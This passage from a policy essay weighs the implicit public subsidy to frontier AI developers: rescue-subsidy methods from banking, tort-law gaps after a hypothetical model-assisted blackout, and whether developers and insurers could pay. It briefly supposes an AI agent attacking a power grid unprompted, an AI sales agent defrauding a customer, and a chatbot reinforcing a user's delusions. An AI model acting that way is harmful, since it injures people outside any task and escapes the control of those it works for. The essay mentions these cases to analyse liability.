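which gives π = 10 percent, and the guarantee is worth 3 instead of 1.5. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. The government would pay out 1.5 on average, but a private investor would demand 3 to make the same promise.

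For real banks, the choice between past share prices and option prices can change the estimated subsidy fourfold. Noss and Sowerbutts used British banks' share prices to estimate how far the banks' assets might fall. They put the 2010 subsidy at about £30 billion based on past share price movements, and at about £120 billion based on the prices of options on the same shares, which include investors' dislike of risk.

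Other assumptions matter just as much. Oxera, a consultancy, used the option method to estimate the 2010 subsidy at £5.9 billion. Noss and Sowerbutts show that lowering Oxera's discount rate from 5 percent to 1.2 percent raises the estimate to £41 billion, partly because the banks' assets then grow more slowly in the model. Assuming the government can step in at any time during the year, rather than only at the end, raises it to £90 billion. Allowing for sudden jumps in share prices raises it to £123 billion.

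The IMF used a related method based on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. It used each bank's share price to estimate what the swap would cost if no rescue were expected, and treated the difference between this estimate and the actual price as the value of the guarantee. This assumes that shareholders expect nothing from a rescue, although governments protected some of them in 2008.

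### Did the subsidy disappear after the reforms?

After 2008, governments made large banks hold more capital and created legal procedures for closing them without public money. Estimates differ on how much these changes reduced the value of an expected rescue.

| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noss and Sowerbutts | Ratings, four UK banks, 2010 | about £40 billion |
| Noss and Sowerbutts | Option value, same banks, 2010 | about £30 billion or £120 billion |
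| IMF | Ratings, 2013 | US 15 basis points, euro area 60 |
| IMF | Default swaps and share prices, 2013 | US 15 basis points, euro area 90 |
| Siegert and Willison | Review of comparisons by size | 30 basis points in the long run, over 100 in 2009 |
| Siegert and Willison | Review of default models | −6 to 25 basis points in the long run, 10 to 350 in 2009 |
| Palhau Mora | Ratings, Canada, 2017 | 22 to 26 basis points |
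| Palhau Mora | Option value, six Canadian banks | C$19 billion in 2009, C$0.5 billion in 2017 |

The IMF estimated the subsidy to the most important global banks in 2011–12 at $15 billion to $70 billion for the United States and $90 billion to $300 billion for the euro area.

*Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, provides the best evidence that the subsidy had disappeared. It ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare borrowing costs for a bank with $1 trillion in assets and one with $10 billion. All 42 showed lower costs for the larger bank in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed higher costs for the larger bank.

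According to American Banker's *All Sides Claim Victory in Wake of GAO Report on TBTF*, the industry's supporters cheered that second result. Senator David Vitter, a critic of the large banks, said the debate about whether a subsidy existed was over.

Both readings can be partly right, because the spread depends on the chance of distress as well as the chance of a rescue. If the bank in the first example became ten times safer, its saving would fall from 60 basis points to 6, even if its lenders were as sure of a rescue as before. Consistent with this, the IMF estimated that support in 2013 was worth about 15 basis points to an average large American bank, but about 75 to one already in distress. The second figure was still higher than before the crisis. GAO also found that large banks might still have had an advantage in 2010–13 if credit risk had stayed at crisis levels.

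The Canadian estimates split the same way. The option value fell by 97 percent between 2009 and 2017 as banks became safer, while the ratings method showed a small increase. The reforms probably did more to make banks less likely to need a rescue than to convince lenders that none would come. Lenders' expectation of rescues gained some support after these studies, when American regulators in 2023 protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank well above the insurance limit, though they let its shareholders and bondholders take losses.

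### Trying the methods on AI developers

A comparison by size requires similar companies that differ mainly in whether a government would rescue them. This is possible with thousands of banks, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they differ greatly. Google's borrowing costs reflect its advertising business more than its AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have few close peers, and a smaller AI company would differ from them in its products and prospects as well as in its chance of a rescue.

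Companies other than the AI developer may owe much of the relevant debt. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, describes infrastructure companies borrowing billions against computer chips, data centres and expected lease payments, often through special-purpose vehicles (separate companies set up to hold particular assets and debts). Their lenders get repaid only if the tenant keeps paying rent. If lenders expected a government to save an AI developer, part of the discount would therefore go to the developer's landlord as a lower interest rate.

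The ratings method doesn't work for AI companies because it needs two grades for the same company, one that includes expected public support and one that doesn't. Palhau Mora notes that this double grade is specific to banks, since rating agencies don't normally assume extraordinary public support for other companies.

The option method could work for any company with traded shares and known debts, but it often gives a very small value. If the two-state bank owed 10 instead of 90, the guarantee would be worth nothing, because even in the bad state the bank would have 60 to repay its lenders. Banks fund most of their assets with debt, whereas a developer that raises most of its money by selling shares has much less debt to guarantee.

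Cheap capital is also weak evidence of a subsidy, because it may only reflect expected growth. Suppose investors want a 10 percent return. A share that pays $1 a year forever is worth $10 to them, but a share whose annual payment starts at $1 and grows by 8 percent a year is worth $50. The growing company can sell its shares for five times as much, even though investors demand the same return and have not ignored any risk. Lenders may also charge a growing company less because they expect it to be able to sell more shares if it runs short of cash.

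A better test for AI would measure how borrowing costs change when the chance of a rescue changes. In 1984 an American official told Congress that the country's eleven largest banks were too big to fail. Siegert and Willison report that before this testimony, a one-step fall in a bank's credit rating added about 14.5 basis points to its borrowing cost. Afterwards, the same fall added 15 basis points for banks the press had identified as protected and 40 for other banks. Lenders were apparently less concerned about risk at the protected banks than at the others.

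Economists could look for the same pattern in AI debt when officials promise or rule out support. This test would measure only the change in investors' expectations of support, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of other news about the industry.

### Rescued lenders and unpaid victims

Even a perfect estimate of the rescue subsidy would leave out the asset gap, because the estimate measures lenders' gains rather than accident victims' losses.

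Suppose a developer has $120 billion in assets and $20 billion of unsecured debt. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves it owing $500 billion in damages and cuts its assets to $60 billion. If lenders and victims share what is left in proportion to their claims, their positions are as follows.

| Billions of dollars | Claim | Recovered | Lost | Expected loss per year |
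|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 20 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 0.18 |
| Victims | 500 | 57.7 | 442.3 | 4.42 |

Lenders who understand this risk will charge about 88 basis points for it. The market therefore puts a price on catastrophe, but only on the lenders' share of the loss. If the government promised to repay the lenders, the developer would save about $180 million a year, but the victims would still face an expected loss of $4.4 billion.

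Merton's arithmetic does apply to the victims. Limited liability gives shareholders another put option, because they can hand over a company worth $60 billion instead of the $520 billion it owes. The victims have in effect given them most of that option for nothing. No market price shows what the option is worth, so the inputs have to come from direct estimates of how likely and how large the harm would be.

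Public statements about AI can make the two benefits hard to distinguish. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" and that the government will not be their "liability shield". His statement concerns damages, so it leaves open whether a government would protect a developer's lenders. It also provides no money to pay the victims of a bankrupt developer.

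### Would a government rescue an AI developer?

In late 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon retreated from the idea, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said no bailout was being considered. Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout, because the impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing their support. Banks that seem too big to fail receive the same benefit before any crisis.

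The argument for expecting a rescue is that so much now depends on AI. Leicht points to the stock market's reliance on AI companies, OpenAI's deals with businesses and foreign governments, and AI's strategic value. Schiff estimates that AI makes up 3.6 percent of the American economy and will attract nearly $1 trillion of investment in 2026, with banks, insurers and pension funds among the lenders. The state would also have an investment to protect if it took a stake in AI companies, an idea that Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, links to President Trump.

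Leicht nevertheless doubts that a bailout was ever likely. The United States rescued its carmakers in 2008–09 to save jobs, and it rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 to preserve military capacity. OpenAI employs few people by comparison, and a crash would weaken the claim that its technology was indispensable. Other companies could use its chips, data centres and engineers. AI is also unpopular with voters. According to TMTPost's *哈塞特反驳AI融资担忧，称该行业不存在被全面抛售的风险*, White House adviser Kevin Hassett similarly said that well-funded companies might step in if an AI firm got into trouble, though he did not expect them to need to.

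The strongest reason to doubt that the method fits AI is that an AI developer can probably go bankrupt without stopping work, so a government may be able to preserve the technology without rescuing the creditors. A failing bank can lose its depositors within days, and ordinary insolvency procedures were too slow in 2008 to keep banks' payments and accounts running. A bankrupt AI developer could keep serving its models while a court settled its debts, or a government that needed the models could take the company over without repaying its lenders.

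This argument is weaker if many companies fail together. Leicht doubts that OpenAI could collapse without bringing down the rest of the industry, and losses on data-centre loans could reach the banks. Bessent has played down any such "systemic" danger (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). But Schiff recalls that officials also said before 2008 that the trouble in subprime mortgages was contained.

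Schiff wants Congress to rule out a taxpayer bailout now. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to make the same promise, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist technology companies' demands after a crash. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call favours in a permitting bill a "bailout". Those favours may well be a subsidy, but they differ from repaying a failed company's lenders.

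Governments can easily promise not to rescue lenders, but such promises are hard to keep in a crisis. The IMF found that lenders still expected rescues of distressed American banks in 2013, three years after Congress had passed a law meant to end them. If AI loans threatened the banking system, a government would probably protect the banks and other lenders whatever it had said in 2026, and the expectation of that protection would make credit somewhat cheaper for AI developers beforehand. Lenders would have much less reason to expect repayment if a single developer failed alone, especially after its own model had caused a disaster.

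## What would an AI developer legally owe after a catastrophe?

The victims in the last example had a legal claim to all $500 billion of their losses. Victims of a real AI catastrophe might have a claim to much less, because American law could release the developer from liability for most of the losses. The legal gap is the part of the losses for which the developer would not be liable.

Suppose an outsider with modest skills uses a frontier model to find flaws in the software that controls a power grid, writes an attack with the model's help and blacks out a region for two weeks. The hypothetical losses total $100 billion: $10 billion from deaths and injuries, $15 billion from damaged property and its consequences, and $75 billion in income lost by businesses that had no power but suffered no property damage. The attacker has no money, so the victims sue the developer.

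Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Victims must therefore prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm for which they can recover damages.

### Duty and breach

Duty should be the easiest element to establish for people who suffered physical harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care towards anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. That would cover a patient who died when a ventilator stopped, or a factory owner whose furnace was ruined. The developer's terms of service would not bind them, since they never agreed to those terms.

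But courts have sometimes narrowed this duty after a blackout. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building and sued the electricity company. The state's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed him no duty there because his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits. A court with the same concern could exclude some of the $25 billion of physical harm in the invented case, though a developer that helped cause a blackout is in a weaker position than a company that failed to supply a service.

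The victims would next need to show that the developer was careless, for example that it released the model after its own tests had revealed the danger, or that it left out a safeguard its competitors used. If the developer took reasonable care and the attacker still got past its safeguards, it owes nothing and others bear the whole $100 billion.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Ramakrishnan expects that when a model behaves outrageously, victims will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but that the cost of finding it will lower settlements and deter some suits. He suggests letting juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. That might not help in the grid case, because if the attacker posed as an engineer testing the grid's security,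 the model may have done what it should do for a real engineer.

The best evidence of carelessness would probably come from the developer's own safety tests. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers or disclose what they find.

### Causation and the attacker's crime

The victims must then show that the blackout would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that legal scholars have largely avoided this question because it is hard to decide whether AI caused an accident. The developer's records of the attacker's conversations might help them. But the developer could argue that if it had turned the attacker away, the attacker would have used a competitor's model, or one with downloadable weights, which nobody can monitor.

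The usual test is all or nothing, so a developer can end up paying too little or too much. Suppose the attacker had a 10 percent chance of success with the careless developer's model and would have had a 6 percent chance without it. The carelessness then accounts for 4 in every 10 successful attacks. Since that is less than half, the victims lose and the developer pays nothing for the risk it added. If the attacker would have had a 4 percent chance without the model, the carelessness accounts for 6 in every 10 successful attacks, and the developer could owe damages for all 10.

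Someone else's deliberate crime can also relieve a careless company of liability for the harm. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that had made the type of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they should have made it harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 because it considered the bombers' crime an unforeseeable intervening cause. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer would owe nothing for a catastrophe that criminals caused with its model.

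An AI developer would have more trouble claiming surprise than a fertiliser company, because developers test their models for hacking ability and publish warnings about it. Many courts also hold that someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. In 2005 a New York jury heard that the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, had ignored warnings about its public garage before the 1993 bombing. The jury found the Port Authority 68 percent at fault and the terrorists 32 percent. The state's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private developer does not have.

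One AI lawsuit already raises a version of this question. In December 2025 First County Bank sued OpenAI over the death of a woman killed by her son, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. As in the grid case, the victim was not the user, but the grid attacker needed technical help rather than encouragement. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), covers both models that people use to inflict harm and models that inflict it themselves. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

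Even a developer that loses in court may owe only part of the damages. In many states, a defendant pays in proportion to its share of the fault, and a jury could also blame the attacker, the grid's operator and the maker of the flawed software. A developer found 30 percent at fault would owe $7.5 billion of the $25 billion of physical harm. The victims would recover nothing for the share assigned to the attacker.

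If the model had attacked the grid without anyone asking it to, the developer would have no criminal to blame. But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, and leave its victims with nobody to sue. His warning seems too pessimistic about physical damage, since victims could still sue over the developer's own carelessness, but it fits financial harm better. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a malfunctioning AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, for which present negligence law might hold nobody liable.

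### Lost income

The developer would probably not owe the largest part of the $100 billion, whatever it did wrong. Negligence law compensates purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A loss is purely financial if it does not follow from an injury or from damage to the victim's property.

Courts apply this rule strictly. In 1997 part of a wall fell from a Manhattan office tower, and the city closed the surrounding streets. A nearby delicatessen had to shut for five weeks, but New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that its owner could not recover the lost income because the collapse had not damaged the delicatessen's property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court reached the same result for businesses near a huge gas leak that had driven thousands of their customers from the area.

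In the grid case, a restaurant whose food spoiled might recover the cost of the food and some of its lost business. The bookshop next door, which closed for two weeks without any property damage, would probably get nothing. New Jersey's courts are more generous to businesses whose losses a defendant could specifically foresee, but most of the $75 billion in losses would go uncompensated.

Defenders of the rule can fairly say that some lost income is not a loss to society, because customers buy the same book later or in another town. An estimate of the subsidy should exclude that income, as the $75 billion in this example does.

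### Would product liability change the result?

The makers of some defective products are liable without proof of carelessness. If that rule applied to AI models, victims would not have to prove that the developer breached its duty of care. But it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general.

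The most important recent decision came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother brought the case after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and, for the claims about design defects, treated the app as a product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling was preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, along with four related cases.

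A similar ruling would be of limited help to the grid victims. Claims about a product's design often depend on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. The developer could still argue that the attacker's misuse caused the blackout, and the businesses would still have no claim for lost income. Ramakrishnan adds that product law may not cover stolen models or models that a developer uses only internally, and many releases of downloadable weights would also fall outside it.

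### What the statutes do

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither creates a compensation scheme or gives victims a new right to sue. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the maximum penalties under state laws of this kind at $1 million to $3 million. Even the higher figure is 0.003 percent of the hypothetical loss, and the state would collect it. The laws could still help victims indirectly, because a developer that broke its own published framework would have a harder time persuading a jury that it had been careful. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

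No American statute sets a general cap on what an AI developer might owe, like the one the Price-Anderson Act sets for reactor owners. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* finds no law that protects software from liability. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from claims over their users' posts, does not cover software in general. However, Weil emphasises in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly restricts punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Congress could also cap liability after a catastrophe, as it did in September 2001, when it limited the airlines' liability for that month's hijackings to their insurance cover.

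European victims will soon have an easier claim for some kinds of harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability. The directive also removes member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items.

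Only individuals can claim under it, though, and only for death, injury and damage to their own property or data. It would not cover the factory's furnace or the bookshop's income. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Proposals in both directions

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be liable for what they build. Current law falls well short of that, and several members of Congress want to change it.

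Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove breach. But the draft deals with harm that AI agents cause, so its effect on the grid case might depend on whether the model carried out the attack or only gave advice.

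Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would create federal product liability claims against developers, including claims for design defects and failure to warn (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

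None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may not welcome it, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Other proposals would protect developers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes giving them immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a limited version in 2025, the RISE Act, for AI tools that professionals such as doctors use. The act would probably not matter in the grid case, because the attacker is not a professional serving a client.

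A federal law could also weaken victims' claims by overriding the state law that negligence suits rely on. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether it would block negligence suits depends on the wording, because courts have held that some federal statutes overriding state "requirements" also block ordinary injury claims. The draft would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could bring fines of up to $365 million, which is far more than under the state laws but less than half a percent of the invented loss.

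Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October, mainly concerns when the government may block a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), registered evaluators would look for catastrophic risks, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge before it could stop a release. None of the provisions the article describes deals with compensation.

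A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed liability in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. That would preserve victims' present rights but leave most of the legal gap open, because a careful developer would still owe nothing for a catastrophe and a careless one might not have to pay the attacker's share of the damages.

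### How large is the legal gap?

Nobody appears to have published a probability that a court would hold a developer liable for a catastrophe. The figures below are rough judgements based on the doctrine and cases above. They all assume that the developer's model actually made the attack possible, and each also assumes that the victims have won the earlier steps.

| What the victims must establish for physical harm | Low | High |
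|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to take reasonable care | 30% | 70% |
| Its failure probably made the difference | 50% | 80% |
| The attacker's crime does not excuse it | 40% | 80% |
| All three | 6% | 45% |

The chance of liability is therefore between about 6 and 45 percent for physical harm and close to zero for purely financial loss. On $25 billion of physical harm, the developer would owe between $1.5 billion and $11.2 billion on average, if it had to pay the other defendants' shares as well as its own. The legal gap is the remaining $89 billion to $98.5 billion. Most such suits would probably settle, for amounts that reflect similar odds.

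The gap depends heavily on the type of catastrophe. If all $100 billion came from deaths, injuries and damaged property, as it might after a biological attack, the same probabilities would leave a gap of $55 billion to $94 billion. For a blackout, the exclusion of lost income matters more than the need to prove fault. Liability without fault, as in the CLAIM Act, would raise the chance of winning the grid case to between 20 and 64 percent, but the developer would still owe only $5 billion to $16 billion on average because lost income would remain excluded.

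Each of these probabilities could be badly wrong. The AI cases so far mostly concern harm to one person or one family, and a judge facing millions of claims may reason as the New York court did about Strauss. The outcome could also vary greatly between states. The law may soon become clearer, since the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, has a project on civil liability for AI that Ramakrishnan helps lead.

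The range also hides large differences between developers. If a company had ignored its own test results, the chance of proving carelessness might be 90 percent, which would raise the top of the range to 58 percent. If a company had followed the industry's best practice, the chance might be only 10 percent, which would lower the bottom of the range to 2 percent. The careful company would therefore leave the public with a larger share of the losses from any given catastrophe, though its care should also make a catastrophe less likely.

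## How much could developers and their insurers pay?

Anthropic warned investors on 26 October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims who won in court would therefore depend mainly on the developer's own money, and any shortfall would be the asset gap.

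### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic also thinks its current policies may be insufficient. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company doubts insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. They are better evidence about what insurance is available, because Anthropic knows what cover insurers have offered it.

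Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurers did not pay all of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. After a catastrophe, the holders of these indemnities and the victims might claim the same money.

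Anthropic has much more cash than insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (EconoTimes), but its cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's rising value had increased the accounting cost of notes that convert into its shares.

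Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company received less if existing shareholders sold some of their own shares, as planned in the prospectus.

### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

A year earlier, Anthropic looked much less able to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether each leading developer could pay a $20 billion judgment. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the article.

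The $20 billion is roughly the most commercial insurance that any company can buy, not an estimate of how much damage AI could do. The largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay a few billion dollars, and a company can hold several of them.

Using figures from around mid-2025, Trout thought it extremely unlikely that having to pay $20 billion would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions. It would probably have bankrupted start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, which earned $100 million a year or less. Trout thought it would probably have bankrupted Anthropic too, but that Anthropic was the most likely of these start-ups to survive by raising more money. OpenAI's investors might also have put in more money, or they might have rushed to sell.

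Those finances are now history. The table repeats the test with later figures for three developers.

| Developer | Mid-2025 finances | Trout's answer | 2026 finances | Answer now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net assets in the hundreds of billions | Could pay | More cash than Anthropic in June | Could pay |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion in annualised revenue, valued at about $60 billion | Probably could not | $131 billion in cash before the share sale | Could pay |
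| OpenAI | Lost a reported $5 billion in 2024, valued at $300 billion | Unclear | Raised $122 billion in March | Probably could pay |

Anthropic's cash would cover the judgment six times over. OpenAI's ability to pay is less certain because the size of a funding round doesn't show how much money a company has left. But if OpenAI had received and not spent even half of the $122 billion, it could pay $20 billion three times over.

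Smaller developers may still fail the test. A company with $100 million of revenue could also release a dangerous model, and almost all of a large damages award against it would go unpaid.

### Why victims cannot collect a company's market value

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion, or 13 times the company's cash in June.

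Victims could not collect nearly this much. The shares belong to investors, who do not owe the company's debts, and most of the share price reflects profits investors expect in future years. A catastrophe caused by one of Anthropic's models would lower those expectations just when the victims needed the money.

Anthropic could try to pay by selling new shares, but this works only if the company is still worth more than it owes. Suppose the business and its cash are together worth $200 billion after an accident. If a court awards victims $100 billion, investors might supply the money, because the company would still be worth $100 billion after paying. If the award is $300 billion, the first $100 billion of new money would go to the victims and leave the new shareholders with nothing, so nobody would invest.

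A bankrupt developer's other assets may also fetch little. Trout observes that start-ups mostly own intangible assets, such as algorithms and a brand, and depend on skilled staff. Those staff can leave for a rival at any time, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements. A buyer might pay a great deal for a leading model, but probably not for one that had just caused a disaster. The developer may not own its chips and data centres, or lenders may be able to seize them before victims receive anything. Trout could not establish whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owned or rented the 200,000 chips in its main supercomputer.

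Suppliers would also compete with the victims for the company's money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's results because of its commitments, and presumably counts fewer of the contracts. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers could resell most of the computing power and claim damages for the rest. Suppose the company had $60 billion left and owed victims $300 billion and suppliers $100 billion. If they shared the money in proportion to their claims, the victims would get $45 billion instead of $60 billion.

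Because of these commitments, Anthropic may also have spent much of its current cash by the time a court rules, since lawsuits over a catastrophe could take years.

A wealthy parent company doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it has limited liability like any other shareholder. The US Supreme Court held in 1998 that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, although it can be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. SpaceX now owns xAI, and CBS News reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Victims of an xAI model could reach that money only if they had a claim against SpaceX itself. The same goes for Musk's personal fortune, which Trout mentions as a source of support for xAI. Musk might choose to rescue the company, but a court could not normally order him to.

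How much Google could pay depends on which company in its corporate group trained and released the model. Victims could pursue the advertising profits if that company also runs the advertising business, but they might collect very little if it is a separate subsidiary with few assets.

### What insurers have promised to pay

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Allen (2026) cites this figure in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic has more than 400 times that amount in cash, and even the full $20 billion in Trout's test would add only 15 percent to its cash. Insurance therefore adds little to what victims could collect from the richest developers.

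Some developers have considered insuring themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI considered this in 2025, when it had raised about $60 billion. A company can do this through a captive, an insurer it owns and funds. Allen rightly calls a captive a "balance sheet partition", because unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers, victims can collect only money that already belonged to the developer.

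Ordinary policies would probably pay little after a catastrophe. Trout writes that they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each claim, and many lawsuits can count as one claim. For example, if a technology company has a $5 million limit per claim and 50 lawsuits follow a data breach, its insurer pays $5 million in total.

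In the hypothetical $100 billion blackout, the developer's insurer could refuse to pay because the power grid is critical infrastructure or because the attacker worked for a foreign government. If the policy did apply, the insurer could argue that all the victims' losses came from one careless release and must share a single policy limit.

Courts do not always accept such arguments, and Trout notes that they tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers cited a war exclusion to refuse to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the case settled in January 2024. But Allen recounts that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

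Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. The company that writes standard American policy wording introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025, available from January 2026. According to Allen, more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and regulators have granted over 80 percent of these requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

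Insurers have retreated somewhat less than the approvals suggest, because an insurer can get permission for an exclusion without using it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Allen also reproduces an industry analysis of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight types of business insurance. Policies exclude the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations, but cover for injuries and property damage from faulty AI remains available for now. Those are the losses for which courts are most likely to award damages under negligence law.

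### Why insurers fear losses that arrive together

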